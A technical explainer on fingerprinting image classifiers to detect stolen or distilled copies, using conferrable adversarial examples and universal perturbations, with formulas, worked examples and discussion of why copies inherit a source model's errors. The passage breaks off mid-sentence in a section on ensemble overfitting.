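# Conferrable examples and universal perturbations as fingerprints of neural networks

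## Derived models, independent models and adversarial examples

Model fingerprinting methods test whether one neural network derives from another. Suppose a company trains an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, and sells access to it over the internet without handing over the network itself. Later, another firm opens a service that does the same job about as well. The owner can send pictures to this service and read the labels it returns, but cannot inspect its weights (the learned numbers that determine a network's answers) or its training data. The owner wants to determine from the labels alone whether the other firm built its service from the owner's network.

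Ordinary images do little to show whether one classifier was derived from another, because any two good classifiers are usually right and so agree on most images. Shared mistakes are more informative. The fingerprints are sets of inputs on which the owner's network makes a known mistake that derived models should repeat and independently trained models should not.

Copying through queries happens on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three AI laboratories that drew over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies. These cases concern language models, whereas research on fingerprints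 made from mistakes has mostly used image classifiers, which are smaller and have a fixed list of possible answers.

### Source, derived and independent models

The source model is the network whose owner wants to recognise copies of it. A derived model is one made from the source model's weights or outputs. An independent model is one trained for the same task without access to the source model.

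Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, define the set of derived models recursively. For a source model $M$,

$$\mathcal{S}_M = \{\,\mathrm{distill}(S, D) : S \in \mathcal{S}_M \cup \{M\}\,\}$$

where $D$ is any dataset and "distill" stands for any process that turns one model into another of similar performance. A copy of a copy therefore still counts as derived.

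Two models can be independent even if they were trained on the same data. Two firms may download the same public dataset, train similar networks on it and get very similar classifiers without either copying the other. A fingerprint that only detects a shared dataset would lead to false accusations against such firms. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* by training their independent models on data that overlapped with the source model's.

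The literature has no settled vocabulary. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) and *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) use the same terms, but the earlier papers each use their own.

| Term used here | Lukas and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues; Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| source model | source model | victim model | protected model |
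| derived model | surrogate model | piracy model | pirated model |
| independent model | reference model | homologous model | independently trained model |

A copier can produce a derived model in two main ways. The first is to obtain the weights and alter them, either to suit a new purpose or to hide their origin. Fine-tuning trains the model further. Pruning deletes the weights or units that matter least. Adversarial training updates the weights on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, so it works directly against any fingerprint made of adversarial inputs. A copier can also combine these steps, for instance by pruning the model and then fine-tuning it to recover the lost accuracy.

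The second route, model extraction, requires only the source model's answers. In the usual procedure, as Peng and colleagues describe it, the copier collects unlabelled pictures, adds some synthetic ones, sends them all to the source model and trains a new network on the labels that come back, repeating the cycle until the new network is good enough. Extraction is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. Anthropic points out that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, but objects to competitors distilling them without permission.

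A model made by extraction can be almost as accurate as its source. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the source model of Lukas and colleagues classified 89.30 percent of test pictures correctly. New networks of the same design, trained on its labels, averaged 89.22 percent. Extraction copies no weights, and the new network may have a different architecture, so anything it inherits must come from the source model's labels.

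### Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function $f$ that maps a picture $x$, a list of $m$ pixel values, to one of $k$ labels. Each possible picture is a point in a space of $m$ dimensions. The points that share a label form a region, and the surfaces where regions meet are the decision boundary. The network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score, so the top two scores are equal on the boundary. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of this space, so two networks can agree on nearly all of them and still have different boundaries in the rest of the space.

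An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reproduce the best-known case, a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labels "panda" and, after the addition of a faint pattern, "gibbon" with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term and set out the search for such inputs as an optimisation problem:

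$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $r$ is the perturbation, the change to each pixel, and $\|r\|_2$ is its length. The attacker picks a wrong label $l$, and the last condition keeps every pixel within the valid range. The solution gives the nearest picture to $x$ that the model labels $l$, so it lies just across the boundary of the region for $l$. Yang and colleagues accept any wrong label, so their condition on the label is $f(x+r) \neq y$, where $y$ is the correct label.

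An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised the sum $c|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r, l)$. The loss falls as the network's confidence in $l$ rises, and they searched for a value of the weight $c$ at which the network gave $x+r$ the label $l$. Their examples for AlexNet, several of which the network classified as ostriches, had an average distortion of about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

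Most later work fixes the size of the change in advance and looks for the most damaging change within it. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form, which without its optional image transformations is

$$\text{maximise } \ell(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

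The perturbation is now $\delta$, and $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label $y$. The perturbation bound $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. With $\epsilon = 0.025$, a pixel in an image with 256 brightness levels can change by about six levels. The usual solver, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back within the bound. Each step needs the gradient of the loss, which anyone with the model's weights can calculate directly.

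### Transfer

An adversarial example made on one model often fools another, and researchers call this transfer. The common measure of transfer is the fooling rate $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of examples that fool the first model and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the second.

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples can transfer between separately trained networks. They made adversarial examples for each of six small classifiers of handwritten digits and tested them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2 percent to 87.1 percent, depending on the pair. Random noise of larger average size caused no errors in two of the six networks, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the effect. Some examples also transferred to networks trained on a separate half of the data.

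This is a difficulty for fingerprinting, since an input that fools every classifier is no use for separating copies from the rest. A stricter notion helps. In targeted transfer the second model must return the same wrong label as the first. For a set of models $\mathcal{M}$ and a target label $t$, Lukas and colleagues write

$$\mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{M}, x; t) = \Pr_{M \in \mathcal{M}}[M(x) = t]$$

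which is simply the share of models in the set that label $x$ as $t$. If 15 models out of 20 do so, the value is 0.75. A conferrable example is an adversarial example for which this share is high among derived models and low among independent ones. Its conferrability score multiplies the share of derived models that return the target label by the share of independent models that do not.

### Universal perturbations

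The perturbations so far belong to one picture each. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single fixed perturbation can change a network's answer on most pictures. Formally, a vector $v$ is a universal adversarial perturbation, or UAP, if it meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

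The first condition keeps the vector $v$ small by limiting its norm to at most $\xi$. The second requires that adding $v$ changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of pictures drawn from the distribution $\mu$ of natural images. Here $\delta$ no longer denotes a perturbation but, by convention, the share of pictures whose label may stay the same. If $\delta = 0.2$, $v$ must change the label of at least four pictures in five.

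Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) for six well-known image networks, allowing each pixel to change by at most 10 on a scale of about 250. On pictures not used to compute them, the UAPs changed between 77.8 and 93.7 percent of their own network's labels. They also changed between 39.2 and 74.0 percent of the other networks' labels. A UAP's ability to disturb a suspect model is therefore, alone, weak evidence of copying. Peng and colleagues make a finer comparison by measuring how each model's output probabilities shift when the owner adds the source model's UAP to chosen pictures.

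### Generating and verifying a fingerprint

Lukas and colleagues describe a fingerprinting method as a pair of algorithms:

- **Generate(M, D)** takes the source model $M$ and its training data $D$. It returns a secret set of inputs $\mathcal{F}$, together with a key $\mathcal{F}_y = \{M(x) : x \in \mathcal{F}\}$ that records the source model's label for each input.
- **Verify($\hat{M}(\mathcal{F})$, $\mathcal{F}_y$)** takes the suspect model's answers to the same inputs and compares them with the key. It returns 1 if it judges the suspect to be derived and 0 if not.

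Yang and colleagues require the inputs to have two properties, robustness and uniqueness. Robustness means that every derived model still returns the recorded label after the copier's alterations. Uniqueness means that independent models return a different label. Both are ideals that cover all possible models of each kind, and an owner can only check them on a sample of those models.

The owner has white-box access to the source model and knows its architecture, weights and training data. The owner has only black-box access to the suspect model, and can send it a limited number of inputs and read the outputs. Geng and colleagues, for example, allow 200 queries in each experiment. The owner does not know the suspect model's architecture, its training data or the method a copier may have used. Generate can therefore use gradients from the source model, while Verify can use only the suspect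 model's outputs.

Assumptions about the copier vary more. Peng and colleagues assume that the copier can only query the source model, but may then fine-tune, prune or otherwise modify the resulting copy. Yang and colleagues assume that the copier already has an unauthorised copy of the weights. Lukas and colleagues assume the most capable copier, with full access to the source model, unlimited computing power and images from the same distribution as the owner's. They limit only the supply of correct labels, reasoning that a copier with plenty of those could train their own model and would not need to steal one.

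They also define the copier's aim as a game. The owner produces a source model and a fingerprint, then receives either an independent model or one the copier has derived, chosen by a coin toss. The copier wins if Verify does no better than guessing which it is. A second game covers evasion. A copier who can spot fingerprint queries among ordinary traffic can refuse them or answer them at random, so the fingerprint inputs should be hard to distinguish from ordinary queries.

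The owner trains a watermark into the model before release, which can reduce its accuracy. A fingerprint relies on behaviour that the finished model already has, so it leaves the model unchanged. Papers don't always use the terms this way. *EverTracer* (2025), a method for language models, uses "fingerprint" for data that the owner injects through training, which makes it a watermark in the sense used here.

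### Match rate and AUC

The simplest way for Verify to compare answers is to count agreements. The match rate of a suspect $\hat{M}$ on a fingerprint of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with recorded labels $y_i$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(\hat{M}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{M}(x_i) = y_i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A suspect that returns the recorded label on 85 inputs out of 100 has a match rate of 0.85. Lukas and colleagues call the same quantity conferrable adversarial example accuracy, or CAEAcc.

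A match rate is informative only if derived models score higher than independent ones. Random guessing among ten classes would give a rate of about 0.10, but Lukas and colleagues measured an average above 0.50 in independent models trained on CIFAR-10. They suggest that independent networks often give the same wrong label partly because some classes are similar; a network that misclassifies a cat, for example, is more likely to answer "dog" than "truck".

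The usual summary of that difference is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Geng and colleagues define as the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. Suppose a fingerprint has match rates of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 on three derived models, and 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 on three independent models. The derived model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.55 and 0.60, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

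The curve in the name plots the share of derived models detected against the share of independent models wrongly flagged, at every possible decision threshold. The threshold is the match rate above which Verify declares a suspect to be derived. In the example, a threshold of 0.70 flags no independent model but misses one of the three derived models. Lowering it to 0.50 detects all three but wrongly flags one independent model. No threshold classifies all six models correctly. An AUC of 1.0 would mean that some threshold classifies all the tested models correctly, while guessing gives 0.5. Values below 0.5 also occur, when independent models tend to match the key more often than derived ones.

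An AUC depends on which models are tested. Lukas and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.0 for derived models that they had retrained on the source model's labels. Geng and colleagues tested against 120 derived models, made by six kinds of alteration, and 120 independent models with six architectures. AUCs from these two tests are not directly comparable, even when the method and dataset are the same.

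## Why copies inherit errors that independent models do not share

Both kinds of fingerprint rely on the assumption that a source model's mistakes reappear far more often in derived models than in independent ones. Lukas and colleagues attribute this to the labels each model learns from. An independent model learns from correct labels, while a model made by extraction learns from the source model's answers. If the source model labels a picture of a cat "dog", the copy lowers its loss by answering "dog" too. Copies made by altering the source model's weights have a more direct reason to repeat its mistakes, since they start out identical to it and a copier who wants to keep the accuracy can't change the weights very much.

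The hypothesis also predicts that a conferrable example must lie where the boundaries of derived and independent models differ, in a region that the source model and its copies assign to one label and independent models to another. Where the boundaries coincide, an adversarial example that crosses one also crosses the other, so it transfers to every model and can't distinguish copies from independent models.

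The best direct evidence comes from *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, in which Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of networks gave the same label. They laid a plane through three random CIFAR-10 images in pixel space and recorded both networks' labels at 2,500 points on it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points on which the networks agree, averaged over 500 planes. They compared each teacher with a distilled network and with a control that had the same architecture and starting weights as the distilled network but was trained in the ordinary way. In almost every pairing, the distilled network agreed with the teacher more than the control did. Lukas and colleagues also found that derived models matched the fingerprint less often as the copier replaced more of the source model's labels with correct ones.

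Copies can also inherit mistakes on ordinary, non-adversarial inputs. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) proposes a baseline, the Anna Karenina Heuristic, named after Tolstoy's remark that every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The owner picks an ordinary picture that the source model gets wrong, sends it to the suspect model, and flags the suspect if it returns the same wrong label. This baseline did at least as well as the published fingerprinting schemes in the paper's comparison, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the errors themselves rather than from how an owner constructs them.

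### Adversarial directions that models share

The other half of the hypothesis, that independent models do not share the errors, fits less easily with research on transfer. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many different directions lead from a picture to a misclassification, and how many of them work on a second model. The gradient of the loss is the direction that raises the loss fastest. A direction at an angle to it can still cause an error if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the gradient's effect. If the loss is roughly linear near the picture, the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that qualify is

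$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \tfrac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\ d\right\}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels. If a fifth of the gradient's effect is enough, there are 25 such directions.

Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected networks for handwritten digits. They found an average of 44.28 perpendicular directions that fooled the first network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the second. Random perturbations built from the directions fooled the first network 99 percent of the time and the second 89 percent. Two convolutional networks, the type more common in image recognition, shared far fewer directions. An average of 15.18 fooled the first network, and only 2.24 of these also fooled the second, but random perturbations built from the directions still fooled the second network 63 percent of the time.

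They also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. On the line from a digit towards an adversarial example, one network's boundary was an average of 1.64 from the digit, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A conferrable example on such a line would have to fall inside that gap, which is about a fifth as wide as the distance from the digit to the first boundary. The experiments used perturbations of length 5, which overshoot both boundaries.

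Adversarial examples do not always transfer, however. Tramèr and colleagues found that they did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model on a modified version of the digit dataset. Recent work still uses the idea of overlapping adversarial subspaces. For example, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues that the overlap between models is too large to test exhaustively.

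These measurements count any wrong label as a transfer, but a fingerprint requires the same wrong label, which is much harder to achieve. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes a large-scale study in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures at all. In a targeted attack, however, the attacker may choose an unlikely label, such as "ship" for a cat. Lukas and colleagues record whatever wrong label the source model outputs, and that label may well be the easiest one to reach in another network too.

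### Correlated gradients in substitute models

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) compared the gradients of a source model with those of models extracted from it, which they call substitutes. The sign of the gradient at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel raises or lowers the loss. A common one-step attack changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction its sign gives, so two networks with identical signs would yield identical perturbations.

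To test whether the signs were related, they counted how often each pixel had a positive sign in the substitute (frequency $p_{ij}$), in the source model ($q_{ij}$) and in both at once ($r_{ij}$), over $N$ pictures of digits. If the two networks were unrelated, $r_{ij}$ would be close to $p_{ij}q_{ij}$. The chi-square statistic adds up the departures from that:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(r_{ij}N - p_{ij}q_{ij}N)^2}{p_{ij}q_{ij}N}$$

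Substitutes with nine different architectures scored between 61,403 and 88,813, while a pair of random sign matrices scored 596, so the gradients were clearly correlated. Agreement on the central pixels, where the digits are, grew as the substitutes trained.

Peng and colleagues cite this test as evidence that a derived model's gradients depend on the source model's. They contrast derived models with independent ones, whose UAPs they assume are unrelated because the models train separately. The test does not support that contrast, because Papernot and colleagues compared substitutes with random matrices, not with independently trained digit classifiers, which would also learn to rely on the central pixels. Papernot and colleagues conjecture that any two similar architectures have correlated gradients on the same kind of data. The size of the score also does not measure inheritance, since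 it was lowest for the substitute with the source model's architecture, even though that substitute's adversarial examples transferred best.

### Fragile features of the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a reason to expect shared errors among independent models. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small perturbation:

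$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations. Many features meet the first condition but not the second, because they are faint patterns that predict the class but can be reversed by a small perturbation. People don't notice these fragile features, but networks use them along with the others because ordinary training rewards only accuracy.

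To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues assigned each class of CIFAR-10 a different, wrong class. They perturbed every picture slightly until a standard classifier put it in the assigned class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified 43.7 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent after normal training. When they chose the wrong classes at random, accuracy rose to 63.3 percent. The network could only have learned this from the small perturbations, so they must contain patterns that predict the true classes of ordinary pictures.

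Since the patterns belong to the data, separately trained networks should pick up many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five architectures on the mislabelled pictures. The original classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these pictures.

This account complicates fingerprinting, but the same experiment also helps to explain why copies inherit errors. The experiment closely resembles model extraction, because another classifier labeled every training picture, and the new network learned that classifier's fragile features from those labels alone.

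Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that do not transfer between models and that a new network cannot learn to classify from. This limits which errors can serve as a fingerprint that survives extraction. Independent models will probably share a mistake that rests on a strong pattern in the data, while a copier's new network has little from which to learn a mistake that reflects nothing in the data. Conferrable examples presumably exploit patterns between these extremes, which the source model relies on more than other networks do but which still influence its labels.

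How widely networks share fragile features also depends on how they are trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares networks trained on labels with those trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and finds that adversarial examples hardly transfer between these groups. Fingerprinting tests usually use source and independent models that were all trained on labels, so the sharing between them should be strongest.

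### How reproducible decision boundaries are

Somepalli and colleagues found that separately trained networks often learn similar decision boundaries, although later fingerprinting papers cite them for the claim that each model has a boundary of its own. Two ResNet-18 networks with different random starting weights agreed on 80 to 87 percent of the points in the planes of input space examined, depending on the training algorithm. Different convolutional architectures also had very similar boundaries, and wider networks had more reproducible ones. Vision transformers and fully connected networks had boundaries clearly different from those of convolutional networks and from each other's. Boundaries varied greatly from run to run only in networks with barely enough capacity to fit their training data.

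Cao, Jia and Gong (2019) reached the other conclusion in *IPGuard*, an earlier fingerprinting method that uses points close to the boundary. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, networks with the source model's architecture but different starting weights had match rates near zero for every method compared except a one-step attack. The two results are compatible because most points in a plane through three photographs lie well inside some region, so two networks can agree on most of the plane and still disagree close to the boundary, where the IPGuard points lie. The planes also run between photographs, not in adversarial directions. Somepalli and colleagues rule out only the stronger claim that a different random start gives a network a wholly different boundary.

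A label is also a coarse output, so independent networks can share many of the changes that preserve it. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) tests pairs of networks that differ only in their random start. When the networks predict a numerical property of molecules, rotations that leave the first network's output unchanged disturb the second about as much as random rotations do. For digit classifiers, a rotation that preserves the first network's label also preserves the second's 76 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random rotations.

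### Why independent models match half of the fingerprint

Lukas and colleagues measured a match rate above 50 percent in independent CIFAR-10 models, which they partly explain by similar classes attracting the same mistakes. Their evidence is a confusion matrix of the fingerprint, which counts how often each original class occurs with each wrong label. The wrong labels were spread evenly over the ten classes, so a few common labels did not cause the high rate. The matrix was roughly symmetric, and similar classes, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck, were paired most often. Lukas and colleagues estimate that this pairing moves the baseline match rate towards 50 percent for many inputs.

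Their second dataset has 100 classes, so guessing would give 1 percent, but independent models still matched between 34 and 61 percent of the fingerprint. The perturbations were six times as large as on CIFAR-10, which accounts for some of this. Accuracy may matter as well:

| Independent model | Test accuracy (%) | Match rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 54.10 | 34 |
| ResNet20 | 55.00 | 47 |
| DenseNet | 55.95 | 47 |
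| ResNet56 | 59.10 | 50 |
| MobileNetV2 | 62.90 | 61 |

Five architectures are too few to establish a trend, but *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) summarises earlier work that also found more transfer between models with high accuracy and similar architectures. An accurate independent model may therefore be harder to clear of copying than a less accurate one.

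Shared training data also raises the match rate. Lukas and colleagues trained some independent models on CINIC, which extends CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. These models matched the fingerprint significantly less often than independent models trained on CIFAR-10. Models extracted with CINIC pictures matched slightly more often than those extracted with CIFAR-10. Both results fit the hypothesis, because changing the pictures weakens the resemblance between independent models, but a copy still takes its errors from the source model's labels.

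Peng and colleagues found no such effect of shared data. They trained 20 independent models on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and varied the overlap with the source model's training pictures from 0 to 90 percent. The overlap did not make their method worse at telling these models from copies. However, even the models with no overlap were trained on pictures from the same collection, whereas CINIC includes pictures from other sources. Sharing individual pictures may matter less than sharing a source of pictures, which would agree with Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of one dataset.

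### Points on the boundary and universal perturbations

Even where a copy inherits the general shape of the source model's boundary, it may not reproduce the details. Peng and colleagues tested this with points exactly on the source model's boundary. They took two pictures from different classes, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and searched the line between them for a mixture

$$\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

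at which the source model's two highest confidences differed by less than $10^{-6}$. They then gave these points to extracted copies. The copies' two highest confidences were far apart, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the points lie well away from the copies' boundaries.

A gap in confidence measures distance only indirectly, and the test included no independent models, so it does not show whether copies are closer to the source model than other networks are. Lukas and colleagues tested both copies and independent models on a fingerprint they made with IPGuard. Retrained copies gave the recorded label on 17.61 percent of its points, and independent models on 16.29 percent, so points this close to the boundary barely separate the two groups after extraction. Geng and colleagues later moved their inputs towards places where several boundaries meet, to leave a larger margin for boundary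 shifts.

Peng and colleagues argue that a copy inherits universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) more reliably than ordinary adversarial examples. An ordinary example depends on the boundary around one picture, which extraction can easily shift. A UAP has to work on most pictures, so it reflects directions that many parts of the boundary share. In their view, a copy reproduces these directions before it gets the local details right. To check this, they replaced the UAP in their method with a separate perturbation of about the same size for each picture. Similarity scores then clustered less tightly near 1 for copies and near 0 for independent models.

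Independent models also seem to share fewer of the features that UAPs exploit. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) tested perturbations made on a ResNet-18 against a VGG16 and a second ResNet-18 with a different random initialization. Universal perturbations transferred much less than ordinary ones to both networks. The experiment included no derived models, but Peng and colleagues found that the source model's UAPs were about three times closer to those of its copies than to those of independent models.

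## Generating conferrable examples with an ensemble of models

An owner who wants a conferrable example has to predict how other people's models will answer it, including models that do not exist yet. Lukas and colleagues base the prediction on a sample. In their Conferrable Ensemble Method, the owner trains a pool of derived models and a pool of independent ones, then searches for perturbed pictures on which the two pools disagree. For CIFAR-10 the procedure has four steps:

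1. Train 18 derived models on the source model's labels and 18 independent models on the correct labels.
2. Combine the 36 models into one ensemble, which gives a class a high value when the derived models favour it and the independent models don't.
3. Take ordinary pictures and perturb each one, within the bound $\epsilon$, to raise the ensemble's highest value.
4. Keep the pictures that have a conferrability score of at least 0.95 on the pools, and record the source model's label for each as the key.

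### The conferrability score

The score combines two transfer rates. For a pool $\mathcal{S}$ of derived models, a pool $\mathcal{R}$ of independent models and a wrong label $t$,

$$\mathrm{Confer}(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{R}, x; t) = \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{S}, x; t)\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{R}, x; t)\bigr)$$

where Transfer is the share of a pool that labels $x$ as $t$. Suppose each pool has five models, and the source model labels a perturbed picture of a cat "dog". The score then depends on how many models in each pool also answer "dog":

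| Derived models answering "dog" | Independent models answering "dog" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.0 × 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 × 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 × 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 × 1.0 | 0.00 |

A picture that fools all ten models scores zero, the same as one that fools none of them.

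Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. A score of 0.40 can mean that every copy repeats the mistake but so do 60% of independent models, or that no independent model repeats it but only 40% of copies do. If the same share $s$ of each pool gives the label, the score is $s(1-s)$, which reaches 0.25 at $s = 0.5$. An average score below 0.25 therefore doesn't prove that a set of inputs separates copies from other models.

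### A score with a gradient

The score can't guide the search directly, because it counts labels. A tiny change to a pixel usually changes no model's label, so the score stays where it is and gives no hint of which way to move. Lukas and colleagues replace the counts with averages of the models' outputs, which vary smoothly with the picture:

$$\mathrm{Surr}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{Dropout}_{0.3}(S(x)), \qquad \mathrm{Ref}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathrm{Dropout}_{0.3}(R(x))$$

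Here $S(x)$ and $R(x)$ are lists of probabilities, one for each class. Dropout sets a random 30 percent of the outputs to zero at each step of the search. This repeatedly removes the contribution of models that a perturbation may depend on, so the search favours perturbations that work on the whole pool over those that work only because of a few particular models.

The ensemble combines the two averages in the same way as the conferrability score, class by class:

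$$M_E(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{Surr}(x)\,(1 - \mathrm{Ref}(x))\bigr)$$

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive values that add up to 1 by raising $e$ to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total.

In an example with three classes and no dropout, the derived models might give a perturbed cat average probabilities of 0.1 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", while the independent models give 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for "cat", 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for "dog" and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "truck". After the softmax, "dog" has a value of 0.47. If the independent models had also given "dog" 0.8, its product would have been 0.16 and its final value 0.35, barely above the 0.33 that each class gets when all the products are equal.

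The final softmax also compresses the scale. With ten classes and no dropout, a perfectly conferrable picture has a product of 1 for one class and 0 for the other nine, so the highest softmax output is $e/(e+9)$, or about 0.23. The ensemble's outputs are useful for comparing perturbations, but they can't be read as conferrability scores.

### The loss and the search

Let $x$ be the original picture and $x'$ the perturbed one. The owner looks for the $x'$ that minimises

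$$L(x, x') = \alpha\,H\bigl(1, \max_t M_E(x')_t\bigr) \;-\; \beta\,H\bigl(M(x), M(x')\bigr) \;+\; \gamma\,H\bigl(M(x'), \mathrm{Surr}(x')\bigr)$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of disagreement that is small when the second argument gives high probability to what the first one indicates. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of the terms, and all three are 1 by default.

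The term weighted by $\alpha$, the only one that involves the independent models, raises the ensemble's value for whichever class is currently highest. The owner doesn't choose the wrong label in advance, so the search can settle on one that is easy to induce in copies but not in independent models.

The term weighted by $\beta$ has a minus sign, so minimising the loss pushes the source model's output on $x'$ away from its output on $x$. Without this term, the search might stop at an image that the source model still classifies correctly. The term weighted by $\gamma$ penalises differences between the derived models' outputs and the source model's output on $x'$. The key consists of the source model's labels, so a mistake that the derived models share with each other but not with the source model would be useless.

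Lukas and colleagues minimise the loss with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of each step to the recent gradients. After each step they clip the perturbation to the bound, as in projected gradient descent.

The last step filters the results with a score threshold of 0.95, using 18 models in each pool. When the score is calculated by counting models, a picture enters the fingerprint only if all 18 derived models give the target label and no independent model does. A single exception in either pool lowers the score to 17/18, or about 0.944.

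### Sensitivity to the weights

Lukas and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the three weights. For each, they generated 50 inputs with $\epsilon = 0.025$, using 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, and measured the average conferrability score on five derived and five independent models outside the ensemble. Adam moves a pixel by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches the $\epsilon$ bound after about 50 steps, well before the search ends.

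The average scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.49, and the default weights gave 0.40. Small values of $\alpha$ did worst because the search then failed to converge. This is consistent with the structure of the loss, since $\alpha$ weights the only term that contains the independent models. When $\alpha$ is small, the loss is close to that of an ordinary attack, which produces examples that transfer well to copies but does nothing to stop them from transferring to independent models too.

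The grid is a rough guide to the best weights. It uses only 50 inputs and ten models, so differences of a few hundredths between combinations may be chance, and the 0.49 is the best of 25 results on the same ten models. The wide range of scores is more informative, since a poor choice of weights can halve the score and bring it below 0.25, a level that inputs with no selectivity can reach. An owner would need to check the weights on models kept out of the ensemble, which means training more models.

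### Overfitting to the ensemble

The examples had nearly perfect conferrability scores on the models in the ensemble, but Lukas and colleagues report averages of 0.49 and 0.24 on unseen models, depending on the setting. Part of this gap arises because the filter keeps only inputs with near-perfect scores on the ensemble. The search also overfits, finding perturbations that suit these 36 networks rather than derived and independent models in general.

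The problem is the same as when a network memorises its training data, with the roles exchanged. Normally the pictures are fixed and training adjusts the weights of the network. Here the networks are fixed and the search adjusts the picture. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) writes the two quantities involved as

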